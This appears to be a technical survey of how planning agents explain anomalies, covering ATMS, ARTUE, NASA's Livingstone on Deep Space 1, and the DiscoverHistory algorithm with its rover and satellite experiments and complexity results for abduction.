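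*Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser* (2024) describes a way to limit this growth. Its system looks for mistakes in software that translates sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. The system turns selected intermediate conclusions into assumptions, each of which passes on only one environment, containing just itself. If the rover treats its ten delays, such as "late on leg 1", as assumptions, the label for all ten legs shrinks to a single environment. The diagnosis system needed these savings to run in real time. However, the shorter label omits the pits and stalls, so an agent that needs the causes has to look them up leg by leg.

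Even with shorter labels, an ATMS may do more than an agent needs. De Kleer designed it to find all solutions and notes that making it find fewer takes extra work, whereas conventional truth maintenance systems are better suited to finding just one.

### ARTUE's explanation component

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes ARTUE, the goal-driven autonomy agent that Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented in 2010. ARTUE detects an anomaly by taking the set difference between what it expected and what it observed. An assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) then generates an explanation, rules written by experts determine which goal to formulate, and the SHOP2 planner produces the plan.

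Powell and colleagues built a version called T-ARTUE, which learns from an expert which goals to select. It stores its decisions as cases, each containing the state, the anomaly, the explanation and the selected goal. The explanation is a set of beliefs, stored as logical statements like those describing the state. The beliefs have no stated order in time, so an explanation is closer to "the rover is in a pit" than to a history of how it got there.

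The state, anomaly and explanation in a T-ARTUE case contain 40 to 70 statements in total, but Powell and colleagues found that one to five are usually enough to identify when a goal applies. T-ARTUE has to learn which statements matter, and it starts by weighting them all equally. An assumed fact therefore initially counts as much as an observed one when the agent looks for a similar case.

In *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014), ARTUE instead searches for consistent explanations with DiscoverHistory, which returns a history of events and a set of assumptions about the initial state. Both papers cite the 2010 work as the source for ARTUE, but the earliest DiscoverHistory paper that Molineaux and Aha cite is from 2011, so the researchers probably replaced the ATMS and kept the agent's name. Results for "ARTUE" can therefore concern either method, depending on when the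 experiment took place.

### Keeping several possibilities or committing to one

An agent can avoid considering many possible states by making the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact not known to be true as false. For example, if a rover does not know whether each of 20 locations has a pit, there are 1,048,576 possible arrangements, but under this assumption it plans as if there were no pits. An ordinary planner can start from that single state, and the agent can revise it after an anomaly.

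The result depends on how designers word the facts in the domain model. If the model uses "pit at L0", an unexplored location counts as safe, but if it uses "firm ground at L0", the same policy treats every unexplored location as unsafe. A rover whose model contains the fact "motor works" would have to treat its motor as broken until it had evidence otherwise. Designers therefore need to word hidden facts so that "false" is the normal case.

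The policy works well when hidden hazards are rare and mistakes are easy to correct. It fails when hazards are common or the first mistake is serious, because the agent's state does not distinguish between "there is no pit" and "nobody has checked". A planner using that state has no basis for adding a ground check before driving, and it will produce the same plan whether the chance of a pit is 1% or 50%. The anomaly that reveals the mistake may appear only after the rover is stuck.

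Committing too early to one explanation of an anomaly can also lead an agent to choose the wrong action. A rover that settles on the pit will start digging, even if a quick motor test would have shown that it needed repair. A rover that keeps both {pit} and {motor fault} as possible explanations can see that the test is worth running.

But if no test is available, a rover that keeps both explanations still has to choose between digging and repair. It needs some other way to rank them, because the basic ATMS does not attach probabilities to environments. Its labels give the rover no reason to prefer the pit, even if pits are a hundred times more common than motor faults.

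An agent also cannot list every possibility when a hidden fact is a continuous quantity. A single pit that could have any depth between 10 centimetres and a metre gives infinitely many possible states. Molineaux and Aha (2015), in *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain*, extend their formal model of explanations to include ambiguous ones. An agent could then assume that there is a pit without specifying its exact depth.

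An agent can combine the two policies. A rover could assume the ground is firm everywhere as long as its drives go as expected, and keep several explanations only for the place where an anomaly occurred. This limits the number of combinations, but the rover still gets no warning before it enters its first pit.

### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

NASA tested a diagnosis engine called Livingstone in flight in May 1999. It was part of Remote Agent, a software package that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for 35 hours over a week, according to MIT Technology Review. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains how its parts worked together. A planner produced plans, and an executive turned them into commands. Livingstone monitored the commands and the incoming sensor data, and used a model of the spacecraft to infer its state. When the executive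 needed to restore some condition, Livingstone recommended a single recovery action.

Livingstone tracked only one diagnostic hypothesis at a time, according to Tech Briefs. This limited the computation it needed on Deep Space 1, where Remote Agent as a whole could use at most 32 MB of memory and 45% of a 20 MHz processor.

The engineers simulated all the planned failures, but the software could not distinguish the signals from real ones. In the two-day run that began on 17 May, they simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. When Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, the command had no effect. It detected that the plan had failed and made a new one that left the camera on. The test scenarios also included a communication failure on the spacecraft's data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed.

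The next morning, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. Engineers used its low-level command interface to gather information and then stopped the experiment. They found that two threads of the executive were each waiting for the other, a deadlock that had not occurred in ground tests despite thousands of chances. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* says the software's ability to diagnose its own problems "proved unexpectedly handy" in this incident. Nayak and colleagues credit the engineers. Livingstone was designed to infer the state of the spacecraft, but this fault was in Remote Agent's own code.

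A second unplanned problem, during a six-hour run on 21 May, did affect the agent's beliefs about the spacecraft. Supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. But the situation was outside the scope of the experiment, and Remote Agent's representation of the spacecraft did not match the spacecraft's actual state afterwards. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and the run continued.

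Nayak and colleagues report that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. Livingstone's were to confirm that commands had taken effect, to detect, locate and recover from failures, and to accept corrections from the ground. This is good evidence that the software could handle failures its designers had anticipated, but weaker evidence that it could handle unexpected ones, since the missing engine confirmation left the agent with a false belief.

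NASA's next version, Livingstone2, tracks several hypotheses at once. According to Tech Briefs, it can also revise an earlier diagnosis when new observations arrive, where the original Livingstone might have settled on the wrong hypothesis. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports encouraging results from a test of a more powerful Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults.

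## How DiscoverHistory builds a history that fits the observations

DiscoverHistory, like Livingstone2, can revise an earlier diagnosis when new observations arrive. It starts from the agent's current account of the past, finds the contradictions in it, and changes the account step by step until none remain. A change can involve an unobserved event or a hidden fact about the starting state, and one explanation can include both.

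### Occurrences and their order

Molineaux and colleagues describe the world with a finite set *P* of propositions, such as "the rover is at L0", each true or false in any state. The agent observes some of these whenever they are true. If the rover can sense its location and an observation does not include "the rover is at L1", the agent can conclude that the rover is not at L1. Other propositions, such as "there is a pit at L0", are hidden and never appear in an observation.

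An explanation consists of occurrences, which come in three types:

- An observation occurrence (obs, *t*): the agent receives the observation obs.
- An action occurrence (*a*, *t*): the agent performs the action *a*.
- An event occurrence (*e*, *t*): the exogenous event *e* takes place.

In each pair, *t* is an occurrence point, which is a position in the history without a clock time. The notation *t*₁ ≺ *t*₂ means that *t*₁ comes before *t*₂.

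The execution history is the sequence obs₀, *a*₁, obs₁, *a*₂, … the agent has recorded. An explanation is a pair χ = (*C*, *R*), where *C* contains the recorded observations and actions, along with any events the agent supposes took place, and *R* is a partial order on these occurrences. The agent can revise only the events, because it knows what it did and what it sensed.

In the paper's worked example, a rover is stuck without knowing it and tries to drive from L0 to L1, which lies to the east. If the history begins at L0, the agent has this explanation when the second observation arrives:

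| Point | Occurrence | What must hold before | What holds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ | *o*₀: observation | at L0 | at L0 |
| *t*₁ | *o*₁: the action "navigate east" | | attempting to move east |
| *t*₂ | *o*₂: the event Rover-Moves | at L0; attempting to move east; no pit at L0 | at L1; not at L0; no longer attempting to move |
| *t*₃ | *o*₃: observation | at L0; not at L1 | at L0; not at L1 |

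The agent predicted *o*₂ before it drove. According to its domain model, a Rover-Moves event follows a drive command unless something prevents it, and the agent had assumed there was no pit.

The model treats the command and the movement as separate occurrences, so the agent can be certain that it gave the command and still conclude that the movement never happened. If "navigate" were a single action that changed the rover's location, the agent would have no separate movement event to remove from the history.

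### Conditions for a plausible explanation

The formal definitions use two relations. If *o* is an action or event, knownbefore(*p*, *o*) holds when *p* is a precondition of *o*, and knownafter(*p*, *o*) holds when *p* is an effect of *o*. If *o* is an observation, both relations hold for everything the agent observed. An occurrence is relevant to *p* if either relation holds for *p* or its negation, ¬*p*.

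An inconsistency is a triple (*p*, *o*, *o*′) that meets three conditions:

- knownafter(¬*p*, *o*): the earlier occurrence leaves *p* false.
- knownbefore(*p*, *o*′): the later occurrence needs *p* to be true.
- No other occurrence relevant to *p* lies between them.

The stuck rover's explanation contains two inconsistencies, (at L0, *o*₂, *o*₃) and (¬at L1, *o*₂, *o*₃). The predicted move takes the rover from L0 to L1, but the next observation shows it at L0 and not at L1. Molineaux and Aha (2014) point out that an anomaly can be interpreted as an inconsistency between the newest observation and an earlier occurrence. An agent can therefore use the same test to detect an anomaly and to check whether an explanation resolves it.

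The other central definition is that of a proximate cause, the occurrence that triggers an event. An occurrence *o* is a proximate cause of the event occurrence (*e*, *t*) if, for some proposition *p*:

- *p* is a precondition of *e*.
- knownafter(*p*, *o*) holds.
- No other occurrence comes between *o* and (*e*, *t*).

In the example, the drive command is the proximate cause of Rover-Moves because it starts the attempt to move and comes immediately before the event.

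An explanation is plausible if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains no inconsistencies.
2. Every event occurrence has a proximate cause in the explanation.
3. Simultaneous occurrences do not conflict. If *o* and *o*′ share an occurrence point, one cannot require *p* beforehand while the other requires ¬*p*, and one cannot produce *p* while the other produces ¬*p*.
4. If all the preconditions of an event hold at some point *t*, the explanation includes that event at *t*.

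The second condition rules out events that happen too late. If a rover gave a drive command on Monday and nothing prevented the move, the agent cannot suppose that the resulting move happened on Wednesday. The fourth condition rules out histories that leave out an event that had to happen.

Assumptions about the starting state must be exempt from the second condition because nothing in the history comes before them. Molineaux and Aha make this exemption explicit in their 2015 version of the formalism.

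### What deterministic events make possible

The agent's domain model is written in PDDL+, a planning language. Fox and Long (2011) introduced PDDL+ in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* to represent changes that the world initiates as well as those that the agent initiates. An event in PDDL+ has the same syntax as an action, with preconditions and effects. In their planetary lander example, a "daybreak" event occurs when it is not yet day and a clock variable has reached zero, and its effect is that it is day. A PDDL+ plan lists the agent's actions but not the events, so the events have to be worked out from the model.

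Daybreak makes one of its own preconditions false, so it cannot immediately occur again. Rover-Moves does the same by ending the attempt to move that triggered it.

Events in DiscoverHistory are compulsory, so an action may trigger events that trigger others. The agent receives its next observation only after this chain ends. Molineaux and colleagues give two reasons for making events deterministic. First, the agent can work out exactly when each event must have occurred, which leaves fewer possible explanations. Second, the domain model stays small. A designer could instead write the consequences of events into the actions as conditional effects, such as "if the ground is firm, the rover moves", but would then have to consider every series of events that could follow each action, and the model would grow exponentially with the number of events.

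Determinism also means that the starting state and the agent's actions together fix the entire history. In principle, an agent could ignore events and search only for a starting state that leads to the right observations, but even a small world has too many starting states for this to be practical. The simulated rovers in the 2012 experiment drove on a grid of 36 locations, each of which could have wind, sand, a pit or any combination of these. That makes 108 hidden facts and more than 10³² possible starting states. DiscoverHistory works backwards from an inconsistency, so it considers a hidden fact only when that fact could help to remove an inconsistency.

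### Repairing an inconsistent history

DiscoverHistory takes an explanation χ and proceeds as follows:

1. If χ contains an inconsistency, select one. Otherwise, go to step 4.
2. Generate a new explanation for every possible way of repairing the selected inconsistency.
3. Start again from step 1 with each new explanation.
4. Check χ for events without causes and for missing events. If it passes, return it as plausible.

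The order in which the algorithm selects inconsistencies may change how long the search takes, but not whether its results are correct. There are three kinds of repair, and the algorithm has to try every one that applies.

**Adding an event.** The first repair is to assume that an event between *o* and *o*′ made *p* true. The algorithm looks for every event that has *p* as an effect and tries it at every position between the two occurrences. Suppose it has selected (¬at L1, *o*₂, *o*₃), the clash over whether the rover is at L1. A second Rover-Moves event after *o*₂ would take the rover away from L1 and remove the clash.

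However, the second move creates a new inconsistency, because it requires the rover to be attempting to move east and the first move has just ended that attempt. The search would need to add another event to restart the attempt. If only a drive command can do so, this line of search fails, because the agent knows it gave just one command.

**Removing an event.** The second repair is to assume that *o* or *o*′ never occurred. Removing the predicted move *o*₂ resolves both original clashes, since the rover then stays at L0, where the agent observed it. But under the fourth plausibility condition, the move had to occur if its preconditions held. The algorithm therefore has to assume that one of them did not hold, and it generates a separate explanation for each precondition.

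DiscoverHistory replaces the move at *t*₂ with a placeholder event. The placeholder has no effects and a single precondition, the opposite of whichever precondition of the move the algorithm treats as false. If that is "no pit at L0", the placeholder requires a pit at L0. This also prevents the algorithm from putting the move back later, because the move and the placeholder would then have conflicting preconditions at the same point.

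As printed, the 2012 pseudocode appears to have one test for this repair reversed. It lets the search remove only events that were absent from the explanation it started with, but the predicted move was already in that explanation. The 2015 version instead prevents the search from removing events that it added itself, which avoids cycles and permits the removal that the example needs.

**Assuming a different initial value.** The third repair applies when *p* is hidden and *o* is the first observation in the history. The algorithm then assumes *p* was true from the start and records this as a special event at *t*₀ that has no preconditions and makes *p* true.

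The stuck rover needs this repair once the algorithm has blamed the ground. The placeholder at *t*₂ requires a pit at L0, while the agent has been treating the pit as absent since *t*₀ under the closed-world assumption. No occurrence between the two has any bearing on the pit, so the algorithm can assume that it was there at the start. The two main ways of removing the move have different results:

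| Precondition that failed | New clash | How the search can continue |
|---|---|---|
| at L0 | the agent observed the rover at L0 at *t*₀ | only by finding events that moved the rover away and later brought it back |
| no pit at L0 | the agent assumed there was no pit | by assuming a pit at L0 from the start |

The algorithm cannot use the third repair for the rover's location, which is observable.

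Because of the restriction to the first observation, an earlier safe drive out of L0 can rule out a pit. That drive would be the last occurrence relevant to the pit, so the algorithm could no longer assume that a pit was there from the start.

### Missing causes and missing events

Once the pit is included, the stuck rover's explanation contains no inconsistencies. The algorithm must still check the second and fourth plausibility conditions, using a subroutine called FindExtraEvents.

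The subroutine first looks for a proximate cause for each event, and rejects the whole explanation if any event lacks one. It then goes through the occurrence points and adds every event whose preconditions hold there. If these additions cause new inconsistencies, the algorithm goes back to making repairs. In the example, the pit blocks the only event that the drive command would have triggered, so there is nothing to add and the algorithm returns the explanation.

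This check can rule out an explanation that at first seems to work. If a motor burn-out always switches off the camera, FindExtraEvents adds the loss of the camera to any history that contains a burn-out. If the camera still works, that history then has a new inconsistency.

### Searching for the fewest changes

Molineaux and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by the number of changes needed to reach it from the agent's previous explanation. The agent reaches the pit explanation in two changes, by removing the predicted move and assuming the pit.

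DiscoverHistory uses iterative deepening to find the best explanations by this measure. It first examines every explanation that is one change away from the original. If none is plausible, it starts again with a limit of two changes, then three, and so on. It stops at the first limit that yields a plausible explanation and returns all the plausible ones at that limit. Starting again repeats some work, but it guarantees that the returned explanations use as few changes as possible.

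Like ATMS labels, the measure does not reflect how likely each cause is. Suppose the domain model also contained the hidden fact "the motor is dead", and Rover-Moves could occur only if this was false. Assuming a dead motor would then take two changes as well, so DiscoverHistory would return both explanations.

The search can become very large. In the domains that Molineaux and Aha used in 2014, an explanation typically had between two and ten possible repairs, so a search seven changes deep could reach between 128 and 10 million explanations at its last level. The 2014 version allowed up to 50 changes, although each search in its experiments took less than 600 seconds.

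Designers therefore set a maximum depth. This limits search time, but a failed search then does not prove that no explanation exists. If the limit is seven changes and the true history is eight changes away, the agent will not find it, even if its domain model contains every event involved.

### How DHAgent uses its explanations

Molineaux and colleagues built the algorithm into an agent called DHAgent. It receives a set of tasks and an initial observation, assumes that every hidden fact is false, and makes a plan. For each action in the plan, it then does the following:

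1. It adds the action to its explanation and uses FindExtraEvents to add the events that the action should trigger.
2. It carries out the action and adds the next observation.
3. If the explanation now contains an inconsistency, it runs DiscoverHistory and adopts the first explanation returned.
4. After any such revision, it works out which facts now hold and makes a new plan from them.

The first step is a prediction, and it uses the same subroutine that later checks explanations.

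DHAgent plans with an extended version of SHOP2, a hierarchical task network planner, which breaks each task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the agent can perform. In *Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha gave such a planner a new algorithm that can project future states even when quantities change continuously and nonlinearly. A planner that predicts events can reject a plan that an event would ruin, or use an event that would help.

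Molineaux and Aha define a fact as holding at time *t* if some occurrence made it true and no later occurrence before *t* made it false. For the stuck rover, the facts that now hold include a pit at L0. The planner can therefore predict that another drive command would fail, and plan to dig the rover out first.

Many replanning systems make a new plan only when an observation breaks a link in the current one, such as when an action fails to produce something that a later action needs. DHAgent responds to any inconsistency. For example, if a rover is unexpectedly covered in sand, DHAgent looks for the cause even if the sand doesn't affect the next few moves in the plan. It may then learn that the location is sandy before it plans a route for another rover through the same place.

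The closest alternative that Molineaux and colleagues discuss is SDR, a planner that considers many possible worlds. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) illustrates it with a grid where two monsters are hiding, each in one of two squares, so there are four possible starting states. SDR picks one of these states and plans on the assumption that its sensors will report what they would in that state. When a sensor reports something else, SDR rules that state out and plans again.

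SDR also keeps track of the states it did not pick. Before it moves the agent into a square, it checks that the square is safe in every state that remains possible. To check, it works backwards from a fact through the recorded actions and observations to see what the fact implies about the starting state. DiscoverHistory also reasons backwards, but unlike SDR, it constructs a series of events that explains the observations.

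In the same grid, an agent following DHAgent's closed-world policy would assume there were no monsters. Molineaux and colleagues defend the policy for worlds where the agent automatically senses whatever it can, and point out that a rover that allowed for every possible pit might never move. SDR's caution makes more sense when the agent can choose to sense something before taking a risk, as it can with the monsters' smell.

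Molineaux and colleagues also argue that SDR will carry out several steps of a faulty plan, because it replans only when it cannot confirm that an action's preconditions hold. They were describing a 2011 version. The idealized algorithm that Brafman and Shani published in 2014 also stops as soon as an observation contradicts the state it picked, so the difference may be smaller than Molineaux and colleagues suggest.

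### Withdrawing an explanation and starting again

DHAgent may adopt the wrong explanation, especially when several require the same number of changes and it takes the first. It can later withdraw assumptions and events that new observations contradict. For example, if it concluded that a pit had trapped the rover and then dug the rover out, it would expect the next drive command to succeed. If the rover still did not move, the agent would have to revise its history again to resolve the new inconsistency.

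The agent can keep an assumption indefinitely if nothing contradicts it. Suppose it wrongly assumes a pit at L0, and the rover gets away for some unrelated reason. If no rover goes back there, no observation will contradict the assumption, and the agent will keep planning routes around L0.

When DiscoverHistory finds no explanation, DHAgent discards its history and treats the latest observation as the first. This lets it continue, since any explanation built on the old history would still contain the inconsistency. But the agent also loses every hidden fact it had inferred, so a rover that had worked out the positions of three pits would again assume that all three locations were safe. The 2015 version keeps its existing explanations when a search fails, and the 2014 work treats such a failure as a sign that an unknown event has occurred.

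### The Rovers and Satellite experiment

Molineaux and colleagues tested DHAgent in two simulated worlds, which they adapted from planning competitions and deliberately designed to include events with hidden triggers.

In the Rovers world, three rovers each had to reach a destination on a six-by-six grid, crossing at least three distinct locations on the way. There were three hidden hazards:

- A pit stopped a rover from moving until it dug itself out, which used a lot of energy.
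- A sandy location covered the rover in sand, which prevented it from sensing its location or recharging.
- A windy location cleared the sand off but could confuse the rover's compass and send it in the wrong direction.

A rover that ran out of energy stopped moving. The problem generator placed each hazard at each location independently, with a probability of 0.1.

In the Satellite world, three satellites had to take eight images of targets drawn from a set of 20. Supernovae could damage instruments pointed at them, motor malfunctions could delay a satellite's turns, and fuel leaks could drain its reserves, after which it could achieve nothing further. The probability of these hidden problems was 0.3.

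The researchers compared DHAgent with a version that did not generate explanations. This version also replanned whenever its prediction was wrong, using the latest observation and any hidden facts consistent with the events its planner had predicted. It could therefore react to a failed drive but could not infer the pit that caused it.

Both agents attempted 25 randomly generated problems in each world, and DHAgent's searches had a limit of seven changes.

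| World | Goals achieved without explanation | Goals achieved with explanation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% | 0.001 |
| Satellite | 52.5% | 76.0% | < 0.001 |

The *p*-values come from a two-tailed paired *t*-test comparing the two agents on the same problems. The percentages correspond to 49 and 59 out of 75 goals in the Rovers world, which has three goals per problem, and to 105 and 152 out of 200 in the Satellite world.

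The researchers then varied the probability of hazards in the Rovers world. With no hazards, both agents achieved every goal, which suggests that the hidden hazards caused the failures in the main test. Both agents did worse as the probability rose to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but DHAgent had a statistically significant advantage at all three levels. At 0.3, when about a third of locations were free of all three hazards, DHAgent achieved goals 50% more often than the other agent.

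These results are good evidence that inferring hidden causes helps an agent when such causes are common and its domain model describes them correctly. They do not show how much it would help in a world not designed around hidden triggers. Some of the goals DHAgent missed may also have been impossible. The experiment did not include an agent that knew every hazard from the start, which would have provided an upper limit on performance.

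The experiment measured only the percentage of goals achieved, so it did not test whether the explanations were true. It also did not test whether an agent needs a full history to get the benefit. A simpler agent that marked the location of every failed drive as a pit might have recovered some of the same goals.

Molineaux and colleagues did not run any rival system. They argue that none could operate in these worlds, because planners such as SDR do not support deterministic exogenous events or problems in which no plan is sure to succeed. But they also say that a designer can represent the same events as conditional effects in a much larger model, so a comparison on a very small version of the Rovers world might have been possible.

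The agents' tasks also stayed the same throughout each problem. When DHAgent inferred that a rover was in a pit, it made a new plan to reach the original destination, with digging as one of the steps. It never had to decide whether to abandon that destination or pursue something else, so the experiment tests how explanations improve replanning but not how they affect the choice of goals.

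## Choosing among rival explanations and keeping them current

When several explanations tie for the fewest changes, DHAgent adopts the first one its search returns, though the order of the results has nothing to do with which explanation is true. Researchers have proposed other rules for choosing, but these often disagree, and finding the best explanation can take longer than an agent can wait. The agent must also be able to revise its choice quickly as new observations arrive.

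### Rules of preference that disagree

Suppose that after a night on Mars, a rover's camera returns no picture and its arm does not move, although the agent had predicted that both would work. One explanation, with a probability of 0.001, is a short circuit in the power line that feeds both devices. The other is independent faults in the camera and the arm, each with a probability of 0.1. Either would certainly cause both failures.

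| Rule | Short circuit | Two faults | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes to the previous explanation | 3 | 4 | short circuit |
| Fewest assumptions | 1 | 2 | short circuit |
| Lowest cost, at 10 per assumption | 10 | 20 | short circuit |
| Lowest cost, at −log₁₀(probability) per assumption | 3 | 2 | two faults |
| Highest probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | two faults |

The short circuit is the simpler explanation, but the two faults together are ten times as probable. A weighted cost can favour either explanation, depending on the weights. If each assumption's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so for independent assumptions the explanation with the lowest total cost is also the most probable.

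The count of changes also depends on what the agent had predicted. In the table, it includes removing the two predicted events. Suppose the agent had also predicted that two heaters, which it cannot sense, would switch on overnight. A short circuit would have stopped them, so the agent would have to remove those events too. The short circuit would then need five changes, and the rule would select the two faults instead, even though no probability had changed.

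Peng and Reggia, in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (1986), worked out when a preference for simplicity leads to the most probable explanation. Their setting is diagnosis in fields such as medicine, where a patient can have several disorders at once. Each disorder *d*ᵢ has a prior probability *p*ᵢ. Each causal link has a strength *c*ᵢⱼ, the probability that *d*ᵢ causes symptom *m*ⱼ when *d*ᵢ is present. The relative likelihood of a set of disorders *D* is the product of three factors:

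- *L*₁ is the probability that *D* causes every symptom that is present. For a single symptom *m*ⱼ, this is 1 − ∏(1 − *c*ᵢⱼ), with the product taken over the disorders in *D*.
- *L*₂ is the probability that *D* causes none of the symptoms that are absent.
- *L*₃ is the product of the prior odds, *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), of the disorders in *D*.

In their example, a patient has symptoms *m*₁ and *m*₃ but not *m*₂ or *m*₄. The rare disorder *d*₁ can cause both *m*₁ and *m*₃. The more common disorders *d*₂ and *d*₃ can each cause one of them.

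| Explanation | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | *L*₃ | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| *d*₂ and *d*₃ | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| all three | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.00028 | 0.000026 |

The pair is about 300 times as likely as *d*₁ alone. The prior odds account for less than a factor of three. Most of the difference comes from *L*₁, because *d*₁ seldom causes either symptom, while *d*₂ and *d*₃ each cause theirs 90% of the time. An agent that knew only how common each disorder was would greatly underestimate the pair's advantage.

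Peng and Reggia conclude that the explanation with the fewest causes is likely to be the most probable if all the priors are small and roughly equal and the causal links are fairly strong. The rover's faults do not meet these conditions because their priors differ by a factor of 100.

A weaker rule rejects an explanation only if the explanation would still account for all the symptoms with one of its disorders removed. Reiter's minimal diagnoses follow this rule. The rule keeps both *d*₁ and the pair as candidates, and it usually keeps the most probable explanation when all the priors are small. But it can occasionally reject the most probable explanation, because adding a common disorder that strongly causes one of the symptoms can make an explanation more probable even if the disorder is not needed. In the example, *d*₁ and *d*₃ together are more likely than *d*₁ alone.

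The calculation assumes that disorders occur independently, that each link has the same strength whatever other disorders are present, and that every symptom has a cause in the model. It also needs a prior probability for every disorder and a strength for every link. In DiscoverHistory's deterministic worlds, the link strengths would be unnecessary, since a complete history either produces the observations or does not. The agent would still need a prior for each hidden fact, which its domain model does not provide.

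### The difficulty of finding the best explanation

Even with all the numbers available, finding the best explanation can take too long. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most researchers believe none exists.

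*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia et al., 2025) reviews complexity results for domain models written in propositional logic. In 1995, Eiter and Gottlob proved that even deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the general case, and researchers believe such problems are harder than any in NP. The extra difficulty arises because an explanation must entail the observation. A program that guesses the right hypotheses must still prove this entailment, which can itself require a long search.

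Some restricted models are easier. Many fault models can be written as Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B, then C". Selman and Levesque studied these rules in *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (1990), starting from de Kleer's ATMS. Researchers already knew that an ATMS could take exponential time, but the proof relied on questions with exponentially many answers, like the 1,024 combinations of causes for a rover that is late on ten legs of its route. Selman and Levesque asked whether the work becomes easy when the program only has to return a small answer. They found that a program can generate some useful explanations quickly, but deciding whether any explanation contains a particular hypothesis is NP-hard. A rover might therefore find one explanation at once and still need a very long time to determine whether a pit could be part of another.

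Bylander and colleagues (1991) defined the best explanation as the most plausible combination of hypotheses that accounts for all the data. Finding it is NP-hard in general, according to *The computational complexity of abduction* (2009), a book chapter based on their work. They also identified a restricted class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently.

Listing or counting all the explanations is even harder, so Schmidt and colleagues propose a computationally easier way to see how explanations vary. They call a hypothesis a facet if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation but not to all. In their example, a sailor finds nobody out for the usual Wednesday race. Either calm winds or a storm could have led to its cancellation, so "calm" and "storm" are facets. "Wednesday" is not a facet because it is part of every minimal explanation.

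For the stuck rover, "pit" and "motor fault" are both facets, meaning that each belongs to some minimal explanations but not all, so testing either would narrow the choice. To check that a hypothesis is dispensable, a program removes it from the permitted assumptions and tests whether an explanation still exists. It is harder to establish that the hypothesis belongs to at least one minimal explanation. Schmidt and colleagues found that identifying a facet is often not much harder than deciding whether any explanation exists. Deciding whether there are two explanations that differ by a given amount is much harder, and is NP-hard even when every rule has the form "if A, then B".

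These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out fast explanation in a particular domain. But better programming is unlikely to remove the problem. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) examines how far algorithms can improve on exhaustive search and, for many types of model, rules out further improvement if the exponential-time hypothesis or its stronger version holds. Both hypotheses are widely used conjectures about the minimum time needed to solve hard logic problems.

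DiscoverHistory faces similar growth. Molineaux and colleagues put the maximum depth of the 2012 search at |*C*| × (2|*E*|)², with up to |*E*| branches at each step, where *C* is the set of occurrences in the history and *E* is the set of possible event occurrences. With only five occurrences and ten possible events, the maximum depth is 2,000. The 2012 agent limited the search by stopping after seven changes.

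### What changed in the 2015 version

Molineaux and Aha's 2015 version of DiscoverHistory no longer guarantees finding the best explanation under its own measure. It uses a weighted cost to guide the search and accepts the first adequate explanation it reaches. They designed it for a simulated military robot that follows an army patrol, carries equipment and must work out what the soldiers are doing. The robot receives only occasional observations, so it must infer the actions that happened between them.

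The 2012 version needed a definite value for every detail of a supposed event, but the 2015 version can leave a detail open as a variable, written with a question mark. For example, the robot can infer that a soldier moved to ?dest57 without deciding where that is. With eight possible destinations, a program without variables would need eight explanations for one such move and 64 for two.

Molineaux and Aha distinguish two standards of plausibility. A strictly plausible explanation has no inconsistencies and no open variables. An ambiguously plausible one may have open variables if each has at least one permitted value. It may also contain an inconsistency that some choice of values would remove without adding a constraint on the order of occurrences. Under both standards, the history must specify which occurrences came before others and which were simultaneous.

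The new version also allows for actions by other agents. An event in DiscoverHistory must occur as soon as its conditions hold, but a soldier who can walk away may choose to stay. The algorithm therefore treats a soldier's action as an assumption, which needs no proximate cause and can occur at any point where its preconditions hold. Describing people requires optional events like these, but optional events make rival explanations harder to eliminate.

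Two new kinds of repair go with these changes. The algorithm can give a variable a value, or it can settle the order of two occurrences. It also follows a fixed policy for deciding which inconsistency to repair first, whereas the 2012 version chose arbitrarily. It goes through these groups and stops at the first that is not empty:

1. Inconsistencies with only one possible repair, or none.
2. Unambiguous inconsistencies that involve the most recently added assumption.
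3. Unambiguous inconsistencies that involve the most recently added event.
4. Unambiguous inconsistencies that involve an assumption whose place in the history is not yet settled.
5. Unambiguous inconsistencies that involve any other occurrence whose place is not yet settled.
6. Ambiguous inconsistencies.

Within a group, the algorithm picks the inconsistency with the fewest possible repairs. An inconsistency with one repair creates no branches, and one with no repairs means that the whole line of search has failed. The middle groups direct the search towards an assumption that is consistent and has a definite place relative to every observation. The algorithm can then calculate all the events that follow from that assumption, a step Molineaux and Aha call event projection. One projection can add many events and remove many inconsistencies.

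### The cost of an explanation

The agent runs a best-first search, which always expands the candidate with the lowest cost so far. The cost has five terms:

| Term | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Age | the number of observations between the earliest occurrence added in this search and the present | prefers recent causes |
| Precedence ambiguity | for each event and action, the number of observations whose order relative to it is open | prefers settled histories |
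| Assumption cost | 10 for each action by another agent and each assumed starting fact | prefers few assumptions |
| Search depth | the candidate's depth in the search tree | prevents endless chains of repairs |
| Event load | 6 for each event added as a repair | leaves more events for projection to find |

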